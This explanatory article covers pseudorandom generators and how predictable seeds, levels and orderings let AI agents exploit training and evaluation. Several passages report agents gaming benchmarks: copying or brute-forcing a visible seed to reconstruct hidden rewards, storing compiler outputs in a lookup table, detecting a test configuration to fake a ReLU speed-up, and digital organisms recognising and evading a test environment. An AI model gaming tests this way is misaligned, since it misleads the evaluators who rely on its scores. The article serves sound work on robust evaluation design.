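# Predictable randomness in the training and evaluation of AI models

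## What makes a random number predictable?

Predictable randomness is a weakness in the training and evaluation of AI models. It occurs when seemingly random numbers determine a test's levels, inputs or scenarios, but the model can remember, work out or recognise what those numbers will produce. During the development of ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of 134 day-long tasks for AI agents, one grader scored controllers for a simulated two-legged robot on a single episode, generated from the same starting value every time. One controller scored 301.5 points on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in a separate evaluation.

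Most programs that need random numbers get them from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) rather than from chance. A PRNG is an algorithm that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed determines the whole sequence. *Random Number Generation* (L'Ecuyer, 1996) defines a PRNG by a finite set of states and two functions. At each step, a transition function T turns the old internal state into a new one, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁), and an output function G turns the new state into the number that the program receives, uₙ = G(sₙ). The calculation has no other inputs, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the state at one step can compute every later output.

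L'Ecuyer defines the seed as the generator's initial state. In some larger designs, the seed determines only part of the state, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Because the number of states is finite, the generator must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on its outputs repeat. The length of the repeating cycle is the period.

### A generator small enough to work by hand

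A linear congruential generator (LCG) multiplies its last value by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a third number, the modulus. Take the rule x → (5x + 3) mod 16 and the seed 7. Five times 7 plus 3 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 on division by 16. From 6 the rule gives 33, hence 1. From 1 it gives 8, and from 8 it gives 43, hence 11. The whole run is

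7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then 4 leads back to 7.

All sixteen possible values appear exactly once, so the period is as long as the modulus allows. A 1962 theorem by Hull and Dobell gives the conditions for this. The added constant and the modulus must share no factor (3 and 16 do not), and the multiplier minus one must be divisible by every prime factor of the modulus, and also by 4 if the modulus is (5 − 1 = 4 meets both conditions). Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) use this theorem to choose their test sequences in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*. Changing the seed only changes where the sequence enters the loop.

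The toy generator produces every number equally often, but its regularities are easy to find. Odd and even numbers alternate, because multiplying by 5 preserves whether a number is odd or even and adding 3 reverses it. The lowest binary digit therefore alternates between 1 and 0, and a program that used it as a coin flip would get exactly half heads and never two in a row. The remainders on division by 4 repeat the sequence 3, 2, 1, 0. Numbers eight places apart always differ by exactly 8, so someone who has seen half the cycle can write down the other half without knowing the rule. Tao and colleagues state that in any full-period LCG whose modulus is a power of two, the w-th lowest bit repeats every 2^w steps.

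Larger constants make this harder to see but don't change the arithmetic. L'Ecuyer gives the example of an LCG with multiplier 16,807, no added constant and modulus 2,147,483,647. Starting from the seed 12,345, it produces 207,482,415, then 1,790,989,824, then 2,035,175,616. Dividing these by the modulus gives 0.0966, 0.8340 and 0.9477, which look arbitrary. Multiplying any of them (at full precision) by the modulus recovers the complete internal state.

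### Evenness, unpredictability and reproducibility

When people call a sequence random, they often mean it has one of three separate properties. The toy generator has only two of them.

Statistical evenness means that all values, and all short runs of values, turn up about equally often. The toy generator produces single numbers evenly, but it produces only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of successive numbers, because each number always has the same successor (6 always follows 7). A generator's period limits the length of the runs that can be even. L'Ecuyer gives the example of a generator with 100 possible outputs and a period of 10,000, which can produce every pair exactly once but only one in a hundred of the million possible triples. Complete evenness also departs from chance. A fair sixteen-sided die shows all its faces in sixteen rolls about once in 880,000 attempts, while the toy generator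 produces all sixteen numbers every time. L'Ecuyer therefore asks for a period several orders of magnitude longer than the number of draws a simulation will use. Researchers can then run batteries of statistical tests to look for remaining defects.

Whether a random number is predictable depends on what the observer knows. In *Random to Whom?*, an episode of the podcast CoRecursive, Adam Gordon Bell and Don McKay discuss a Randall Munroe cartoon in which a function for random numbers always returns 4, with a comment explaining that the number was chosen by a fair dice roll. The roll may well have been fair, but anyone who has read the cartoon knows what the function will return.

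Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, also produces numbers that are evenly spread but predictable. Its sequence repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 outputs, a number about 6,000 digits long. Python's developers call it one of the most extensively tested generators in existence, but also "completely unsuitable for cryptographic purposes" because it is deterministic. Cryptographic generators are deterministic too, so determinism alone doesn't fully explain why it is unsuitable. A generator is cryptographically strong if no feasible computation can predict its next output noticeably better than chance, even from all earlier outputs. NIST defines the output as unpredictable "given that the seed is not known".

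Entropy measures uncertainty about a value in bits, where n bits correspond to 2^n equally likely possibilities. A sequence can have no more entropy than its seed, so a long period can't make up for a seed that is easy to guess. If an evaluator starts the Mersenne Twister from one of 1,000 known seeds, the generator can produce at most 1,000 sequences, and an observer faces about ten bits of uncertainty however long each sequence runs.

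Finally, experimenters want repeated calculations to give identical results. Brown and Nagaya (2011) list this reproducibility first among the reasons why physicists kept using LCGs to simulate particle transport. AI evaluators also need it when they track down a bug or compare two models on the same items, which is why so many of them fix a seed and leave it in the code.

Random test items can be reproducible for the evaluator and still unpredictable to the model. The evaluator can draw a long secret seed, run a cryptographically strong generator from it, and store the seed where the model has no access. The model then cannot predict the items, and the evaluator can replay every one of them later. Problems start when something the experimenter does for convenience gives the model enough information to predict the items.

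### Where chance enters training and evaluation

The most visible use of random numbers is to choose items, such as the level a game-playing agent meets, the questions a benchmark draws from a pool, or the episode a robot controller has to survive. The flaw in the *EdgeBench* grader was in how it chose items.

Random numbers also determine the contents of test items. Stanford's *KernelBench* asks language models to write fast programs for graphics processors, then runs each program on random inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference version. In AutoLab, another benchmark, a sorting task generates 50 million integers from a fixed seed and copies the same array into each of five timed trials. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a program could prepare or store the answer between trials. The agent whose run they audited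 wrote a genuine sorting program, so its score was sound despite this weakness.

Order is easier to overlook, because it can be random without anyone having decided to randomise it. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, which measures how often attackers can mislead an agent through a malicious tool. The benchmark passes its list of tools through an unordered Python collection, and a number called the hash seed determines the order in which Python reads it. For one agent, changing only this seed reversed the verdict on 59 of 400 cases. Across seven agents, changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most five percentage points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Fixing the seed made every run identical, which hid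 the effect of the order without removing it.

Replacing the random order with a fixed rule did not solve the problem either. Sorting the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised the rate of successful attacks by up to 19 points, because the attackers' tools came first under the benchmark's naming convention.

The timing of inspections is another such choice. The *EdgeBench* software takes snapshots of an agent's work at fixed intervals and scores them without showing the agent the results. An evaluator could instead take the snapshots at random times.

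The last source of chance is the model's own output. A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it should always choose the most probable one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Scores from single runs with the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the grouping of requests on the server all introduce small differences, and one different token early in a run can lead the agent towards another solution. This variation prevents experimenters from reproducing a run, and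 the model cannot predict it.

An agent can benefit from randomness even when it cannot predict it. *EdgeBench* reports that, in a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed from its own program after recognising that more variation made a lucky evaluation more likely. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

### Four routes to prediction

A model has four ways to predict what supposedly random numbers will produce. It can memorise a finite set of seeds, read the seed from code it can open, infer the generator's state from its outputs, or learn regularities that hold for every seed. These call for different fixes, and a stronger generator is the right fix for only some of them.

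**Memorising a finite set.** An environment that uses only 500 seeds has 500 levels, and a model with enough capacity and practice can learn what to do in each. The quality of the generator doesn't matter, because the model only needs to recognise an old number, not predict a new one. The model may store what it needs in its weights, or an agent may write it to a table during the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an agent that used such a table in a compiler-building task whose test programs were public. The environment changed names and spacing in the programs to try to catch stored answers. The agent ran an existing compiler over the public programs and saved the outputs in a table that ignored such changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs, for a score of 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

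Deeper rewrites of the programs made the table miss 98.6% of the time, but generating new programs for each build fixed the problem completely. For tests that run from seeds, the equivalent fix is for the evaluator to draw a never-used seed after the model or its submission is final. *EdgeBench*'s developers moved their control tasks to hidden sets of several seeds. This is less effective if the sets stay the same for long, because repeated scores can still reveal something about them.

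A model that can open the evaluation code, or see the command that starts it, may find the seed there. It can then run the same generator and get the same numbers. Shao and colleagues describe a constructed test, a bandit problem, in which a program must repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. The seed was a visible parameter of the command, and one agent wrote its value, 42, into its solution. A program that used the seed could reconstruct the hidden rewards and choose the best option in every round, which raised the score from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0.

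A cryptographically strong generator would have made no difference here as long as the seed stayed visible, because its guarantee holds only if the seed is secret. The seed must also be hard to guess. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns in its guide for Python programmers that an attacker who guesses the seed can predict the entire sequence. A second agent in the bandit test guessed the seed instead of copying it, trying about 200,000 candidates until one reproduced the first round's data. That many candidates cover fewer than 18 bits of entropy, and no choice of algorithm can make up for a seed that is so easy to find.

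**Inferring the state from outputs.** An observer without access to the seed can work backwards from the numbers. For the toy generator, three numbers can be enough. Suppose the observer knows that the modulus is 16, but not the multiplier or the added constant, and sees 7, 6, 1. The steps between these numbers are −1 and −5. Subtracting successive values cancels the added constant, so each step equals the previous step times the multiplier, which must be 5. The added constant is then 6 − 5 × 7 = −29, or 3 modulo 16, and the observer can compute the rest of the sequence.

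Hiding part of each output makes prediction only somewhat harder. If a program reveals only whether each toy number is at least 8, an observer who knows the rule can always identify the state from five successive answers. Predicting real generators takes more data and more work, but attackers can deduce the Mersenne Twister's internal state from its outputs, according to OpenSSF's guide. Neural networks can also learn to predict some generators. Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to continue LCG sequences whose multipliers and constants were absent from the training data, and succeeded with a known modulus as large as 2^32.

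A stronger generator closes this route if the seed is secret and has enough entropy, but evaluators have to choose one deliberately. *PEP 504*, a proposal to change Python's default generator, complains that developers use the ordinary one when they don't realise their work is security-sensitive. Someone writing a benchmark could easily make the same mistake. Python's alternative draws numbers from the operating system and takes no seed, so an evaluator who wants to replay a test must store the numbers or use a seeded cryptographic generator.

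**Learning what every seed has in common.** Procedural generation, the making of levels, puzzles or scenarios by algorithm from random numbers, always adds structure. A pattern shared by all the products is called a generator regularity, and a model can exploit it without knowing any of the random numbers. For example, one *KernelBench* problem asks for a fast version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its test inputs were all positive. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the test configuration and returned the input unchanged, for a 374-fold speed-up. This shortcut would have worked with any seed, but it failed when the testers supplied negative numbers.

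Shao and colleagues describe a case where the order of the data was predictable. A program had to work out from measurements which variables cause which others, and the data generator always listed causes before their effects. A solution that allowed only earlier variables as causes raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Even the strongest random number generator would have left this clue in place, but shuffling the variables before the program receives them removes it.

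## Did game-playing agents learn their seeds and level generators?

Game-playing agents have memorised individual levels, and they have learned patterns that a level generator puts into everything it makes. No agent in the classic experiments worked out the random number generator behind its levels. Most of those experiments date from 2015 to 2023 and use reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn more numerical reward. Researchers used to routinely train and score an agent on the same game or level, so they couldn't tell from a high score whether it had learned to play or had memorised one level.

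### Atari games without chance

In the 2010s, the usual test was the Arcade Learning Environment, in which an agent plays dozens of old Atari 2600 games on an emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the original console had no source of entropy for generating random numbers. The emulator also started each game in the same state. The same sequence of joystick movements therefore always led to the same result, as if the test had a single seed.

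Some of the paper's authors had built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. The Brute records every sequence of actions it has tried, with the rewards, as a path in a tree. Because the game never varies, trying an action once at a given point shows exactly what it will bring there. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the paths to calculate the best total reward available from each branching point. It then replays the best path so far, occasionally taking a random action in case a better path exists. The tree also stores the screens, but in a deterministic game these follow from the actions and add no information.

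A fixed script of this kind is an open-loop policy, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the current state of the game. The Brute is open-loop and crude, yet in a 2015 comparison it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (Irpan, 2018) describes a Ms. Pac-Man system that also relied on replay. Whenever it completed a level, it saved its moves and repeated them the next time it reached that level. Irpan attributes the difference between 25,000 points and 1 million to this trick. The human record was 266,330.

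Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and repeats the previous one instead:

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where a is the action the agent has chosen and Aₜ is the one the game receives. They set ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late about 19% of the time and two steps late about 5% of the time. A script with 100 changes of action would run exactly as planned about three times in ten trillion attempts. An agent that reacts to the screen can usually correct for the delay.

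They tested the remedy on five games, running each algorithm for 50 million frames and averaging the scores of the last 100 episodes. The table uses DQN as the comparison, a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each action from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
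| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. In the deterministic test, the Brute had outscored DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, even though the Brute replays actions and DQN could cope with small disturbances.

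Researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by making the agent do nothing before play began for a random number of steps, up to 30. This gives at most 31 starting points, or just under five bits of entropy, and the game is deterministic from then on. Algorithms like the Brute still perform well under this rule, and in Freeway the waiting has no effect. Starting from random points in recorded human games has the same weakness.

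Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts a script, but it can also make an agent that plays well lose. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can make the player fall and lose a life. With sticky actions, an agent can send a neutral action before it lands near the edge and will probably stop in time.

*Dopamine* (2018) describes a software framework for experiments with game-playing agents that turns sticky actions on by default. It reports that sticky actions typically lower scores but preserve the ranking of the two learning algorithms compared. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) called random waiting a deprecated method of evaluation and excluded results that relied on it from their list of the best previous scores.

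### The dispute over Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues had reason to be strict, because two years earlier an algorithm from their group at Uber AI Labs had led to a dispute about whether an agent may use determinism during training, even if the final test includes chance.

The Go-Explore algorithm played Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rewards so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning usually failed to leave the first room. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, put the previous best average at 11,347 points. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best sequence of actions leading to each. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image and treats screens with the same image as one situation. It repeatedly selects a situation, returns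 to it by loading a saved emulator state, and tries random actions from there. This phase uses no neural network.

The resulting script fails after a slight change. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to imitate the best scripts while the game delays its start by a varying number of steps, up to 30. These networks averaged 35,410 points. When the archive also used the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, the average rose to 469,209, and some networks scored over 2 million.

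Irpan published a critique the next day. One objection was that the announcement compared Go-Explore's scores with a record set under sticky actions, although Go-Explore had been tested only with random waiting. Irpan expected the team to fix this easily by repeating the second phase with sticky actions.

The more serious objection was that training relied on loading saved states, or replaying a script to return to a situation, which is impossible in many of the problems for which researchers develop these algorithms. Irpan distinguished benchmarks that are worth solving by any method, such as chess, from those in which researchers deliberately withhold information from an algorithm so that the method will transfer to other problems. Irpan considered most reinforcement learning benchmarks closer to the second kind, and wanted to see Montezuma's Revenge solved with sticky actions throughout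 training.

Irpan also doubted that the second phase could always repair a script found in a game without randomness. In an archery game with a tiny target worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50, the best script without wind aims at the tiny target. In strong, unpredictable wind, practice can't make that shot reliable, so the archer should have aimed at the larger target from the start.

Lehman and colleagues replied in December 2018. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, which the networks had not been trained with. The average score fell from 35,410 to 19,540 for the version that used only the screen, and from 469,209 to 72,543 for the version with added information about the game. Both averages still beat the previous record, but the networks had evidently relied on the game's regularity more than tests with random waiting could show. After a second phase with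 sticky actions, the averages were 33,836 and 281,264.

The Go-Explore team also argued that researchers should distinguish randomness in testing from randomness in training. If a simulator is available and only the final agent needs to be reliable, there is no reason to avoid deterministic training. An agent that has to learn in the real world doesn't have that option. The team proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations and acknowledged that it had not yet tested Go-Explore on the second.

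Ecoffet and colleagues filled this gap in the later paper by testing all their final Atari networks with sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, they reported an average of 43,791 points from the screen alone and 1,731,645 with added information about the game. They also built a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a network to return to an earlier situation, so it can handle chance throughout training. This version averaged 97,728 points with added information. The researchers concede part of the archery objection. Some lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat reliably in a game with chance, and although this had not been a major obstacle in their experiments, it could be one elsewhere.

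Go-Explore's use of determinism was a legitimate way to produce a strong player, because the player eventually had to cope with unpredictable delays, a test the Brute never passed. But Go-Explore's original scores were a poor basis for comparing it with algorithms that had learned without saved states. The gap between the two versions' scores, 1,731,645 and 97,728, gives a rough idea of how much saved states helped, though the versions also differ in other ways.

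### Training on a limited set of levels

Sticky actions make the course of a game uncertain, but they leave the levels unchanged. An agent can still learn what to do at every point of a familiar level and recover from small delays. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) calls sticky actions a superficial remedy because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations.

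To detect memorised levels, an experimenter has to test the agent on levels it has never played. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, did this by using separate seeds for training and testing. Their measure was the difference between two averages:

generalisation gap = average reward over the N training seeds − average reward over the M test seeds.

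A large gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning the agent has learned details of its training examples that don't help elsewhere. The researchers kept M at 100 and varied N from 1 to 100. The seed determined how an episode started or where the goal was.

The number of training seeds an agent needed depended heavily on the task. In Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that the agent must swing upwards, about ten were enough. In Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, agents overfitted with very few seeds but could handle new box positions after training on five. When the researchers made Thrower harder by placing five boxes at random and telling the agent which one was the target, agents still overfitted with 100 training seeds.

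Overfitting also depended on the form of the agent's input. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents that received four numbers describing the cart and pole showed no overfitting, while agents that learned from images clearly overfitted.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents could memorise arbitrary rewards. They divided the possible states of a game into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. Agents trained on one seed learned the arbitrary rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorise them all and learned the game's real reward instead, except when the random changes covered every region and left no real signal.

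Training an agent on one level can also make it worse at others. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) used five human-designed levels of a small dungeon game based on Zelda in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. An agent trained only on the first level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. It scored −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58 on the other four, doing worse than random play on three of them.

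Training on four of the levels helped only a little. The agent scored close to the maximum on all four but 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

#### CoinRun and Procgen

These experiments used small sets of seeds or levels. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built the game CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent could overfit to. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. A seed determines each level completely, so the researchers could make as many levels as they wanted.

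The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on levels from freshly drawn seeds. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and they repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. Agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels. It trained on about 2 million levels, out of 2^32 possible seeds, so a given test seed had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having appeared in training.

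In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training reduced overfitting. It improved performance on unseen levels more than any of the standard techniques for limiting overfitting that the team had tried. But the CoinRun paper also cites experiments on generated mazes in which sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent overfitting. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that randomness during play will make up for a small set of levels.

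CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates all its levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that they strongly overfit small sets in almost every game. In some games, agents needed about 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The standard protocol is deliberately difficult, training agents on 500 levels and testing them on the full range the generator can produce.

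In one Procgen experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, much as a player does in an ordinary Atari game. Every episode began on the first level, a success led to the next level, and a failure ended the episode. An agent could continue indefinitely, but it rarely got past the twentieth level.

In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, and their rising training scores looked like progress. When the researchers then drew the sequence of levels at random, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general. The training curve alone did not show this, because all the improvement came from levels the agents had already played.

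These thresholds depend on the agent. Larger networks generalised better in both the CoinRun and the Procgen experiments. Giving an agent memory can make it generalise worse. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that, with 200 training levels, a memory unit made reward-trained agents overfit in two Procgen games, Maze and Jumper, while a third game, Miner, seemed unaffected. The thresholds also come from fairly small networks that started with no knowledge of games, so they are a poor guide to how many levels a large pretrained agent of 2026 would need.

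New test seeds are needed whatever the exact threshold is. In 2026, an *EdgeBench* grader scored a walking robot on one fixed episode, repeating the mistake of the single-level experiments.

### Patterns that every level shares

A test on new seeds can't expose a pattern that the generator puts into every level. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that had learned only to run right and avoid obstacles would collect the coin on new levels too, so the researchers would count it as having generalised.

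Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end, and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its behaviour must look purposeful, which they express as

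p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the paths τ that the agent takes.

Here p_agt is the probability of a path averaged over agents with various possible goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over arbitrary policies, which may have no goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would fail the second condition.

Success rates can hide this behaviour, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and kept running when it missed. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any attempt to reach the coin.

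The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin and runs right still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it would have missed the reward in only about 1% of all training levels. Adding more levels of the original kind would not have helped, since all of them rewarded running right as much as seeking the coin.

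Varying the coin's position within only part of the level can be enough for agents to learn to find it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level at test time.

Agents needed more variation in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents still went to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, agents gradually got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on its usual location until the region was quite large.

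Randomising one feature can also leave another pattern intact. In a further maze experiment, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Both rules fitted the training levels perfectly, so the reward could not show which one the designers meant.

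In Justesen and colleagues' experiments, agents came to depend on the style of the generated levels. The generators could produce between about 10^8 and 10^24 different levels for each game, depending on difficulty, and every training episode used a new one. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, the best agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five levels designed by people, so a huge number of possible levels doesn't guarantee variety in the features that matter. In Solarfox, by contrast, agents earned between 45% and 76% of the maximum score on the human-made levels, compared with 63% on the hardest generated ones.

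#### The alternating mushrooms

The order in which a generator presents items can also be predictable, as researchers who evolve neural networks discovered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated organisms had to learn which foods were safe, for instance that apples were edible and mushrooms poisonous. The researchers reassigned these properties at random in each generation so that evolution couldn't build the answers into the networks. Every organism had to learn them during its lifetime, from a reward or punishment after eating.

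Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the food. The program always alternated edible and poisonous items, so a network could do the opposite of what its last reward suggested, eating one item and leaving the next, without identifying either. The assignment of poison to foods was properly random, but the order of edible and poisonous items had at most one bit of entropy, because the first item determined the rest. The lowest digit of the toy generator has the same defect.

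Presenting the items in random order solved the problem, and the published study, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), used the corrected design. Its networks had eight inputs indicating which food was present, rather than pictures of mushrooms, and two more for reward and punishment. Each simulated day, an organism met four items, two safe and two poisonous, in random order.

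This design leaves a much weaker regularity. An organism that has tried the first three items could infer whether the fourth is safe. Ellefsen and colleagues do not report any network making this inference, which would require remembering the whole day instead of reacting to the last reward.

Researchers don't always regard such a shortcut as a fault. Lehman and colleagues also describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The collection lists this as an elegant and valid solution. But if the experiment had been meant to measure how well organisms follow unfamiliar trails, a count that fits one trail length would have been as misleading as a memorised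 level.

### Overfitting without knowledge of the generator

All these cases show passive overfitting. Training or evolution kept whatever behaviour scored well, and some of that behaviour happened to depend on a fixed level or a repeated pattern. None of the cases shows an agent that examined its levels, inferred how the generator worked and used that to predict something new.

The Brute's designers already knew that the games were deterministic and wrote the replay strategy themselves, so its systematic use of determinism was not learned. The agents in the coin and maze experiments were networks without memory from one moment to the next, so they couldn't collect clues across several levels and calculate the generator's state. Anything they used had to be in their weights already, as a result of many rewarded attempts. The mushroom networks could react to their most recent reward, but selection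 over many generations had produced this reaction.

In the Procgen game Chaser, enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level's seed. An agent that has practised a level could remember what its enemies do. To predict them on a new level, it would have to infer something about the seed or the generator's state, and the Procgen experiments did not test for this. Evidence of such an inference would have to include correct predictions, on new levels, that common patterns in enemy behaviour couldn't explain.

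A cryptographically strong generator with a secret seed would prevent such an inference, but it would not have changed the behavior of the agents that ran past the coin, because the coin's position on the right was not chosen at random. It would also make no difference for generated puzzles given to language models if all the answers follow the same pattern.

Passive selection can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deception. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates when their reproduction speed is held constant. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the organisms began to reproduce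 faster again.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs, stop reproducing during the test, and reproduce quickly once back in the normal environment. He replaced the fixed inputs with random ones from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer recognise the test.

This helped but did not stop the increase. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

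## Can a neural network learn to predict a random number generator?

Neural networks can learn to predict simple random number generators if researchers train them to do so on a lot of raw output. They have succeeded with LCGs, with small versions of the default generator in NumPy (a Python library for numerical work), and with the Mersenne Twister when people who knew its formula chose the inputs. Networks tested on correctly used cryptographic methods have done no better than guessing. All these experiments test whether a network can infer a generator's rule or state from its output, which the game-playing agents never needed to do.

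### Transformers trained on linear congruential generators

In the LCG experiments by Tao and colleagues, the network had to predict each number in a sequence from all the numbers before it. Each sequence followed a rule of the form x → (ax + c) mod m. The test sequences used multipliers a and constants c that were new to the network, so it had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

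A transformer with one layer and one attention head could solve the task when the modulus was 2,048 in both training and testing. (A layer is one round of processing, and an attention head is the part of a layer that draws information from earlier positions.) When the test modulus was also absent from training, the network needed at least three layers, and two heads did substantially better than one.

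In the task with new moduli, the network learned early to predict training sequences that repeated within the stretch it could see, which it could do by copying. It learned sequences with longer periods only much later, and its accuracy on new moduli rose at the same time. A network trained only on short-period sequences never learned to predict sequences with new moduli.

To handle larger moduli, the researchers split each number into digits in base 256. With a fixed modulus of 2^32, they trained a two-layer network on about a million sequences of 512 numbers, which took almost 22 hours on four data-centre processors. The network reached 100% accuracy on unseen multipliers and constants, but only one of five such runs found a solution that stayed at 100%. The number of outputs a network had to see before it predicted perfectly grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so it roughly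 doubled when the modulus grew 16-fold.

For new moduli, the researchers tested values up to 2^16 and used a lower standard, measuring how many outputs the network needed to reach 60% accuracy.

### How the network uses the low digits

The toy generator x → (5x + 3) mod 16 makes the network's method easy to follow. Its first eight numbers in binary are:

| Number | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
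|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0111 | 0110 | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 |

The last digit alternates between 1 and 0, and the last two digits repeat every four steps. To predict the ninth number, an observer can therefore look back four places, to 11, and copy its last two digits. The first two digits are also easier to predict from four places back, because they increase by one over every four steps. They went from 01 to 10 between 7 and 11, so the ninth number must be 1111, or 15.

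This works because r steps of an LCG are equivalent to one step of another LCG:

xₜ₊ᵣ = aʳxₜ + c(1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹) mod m.

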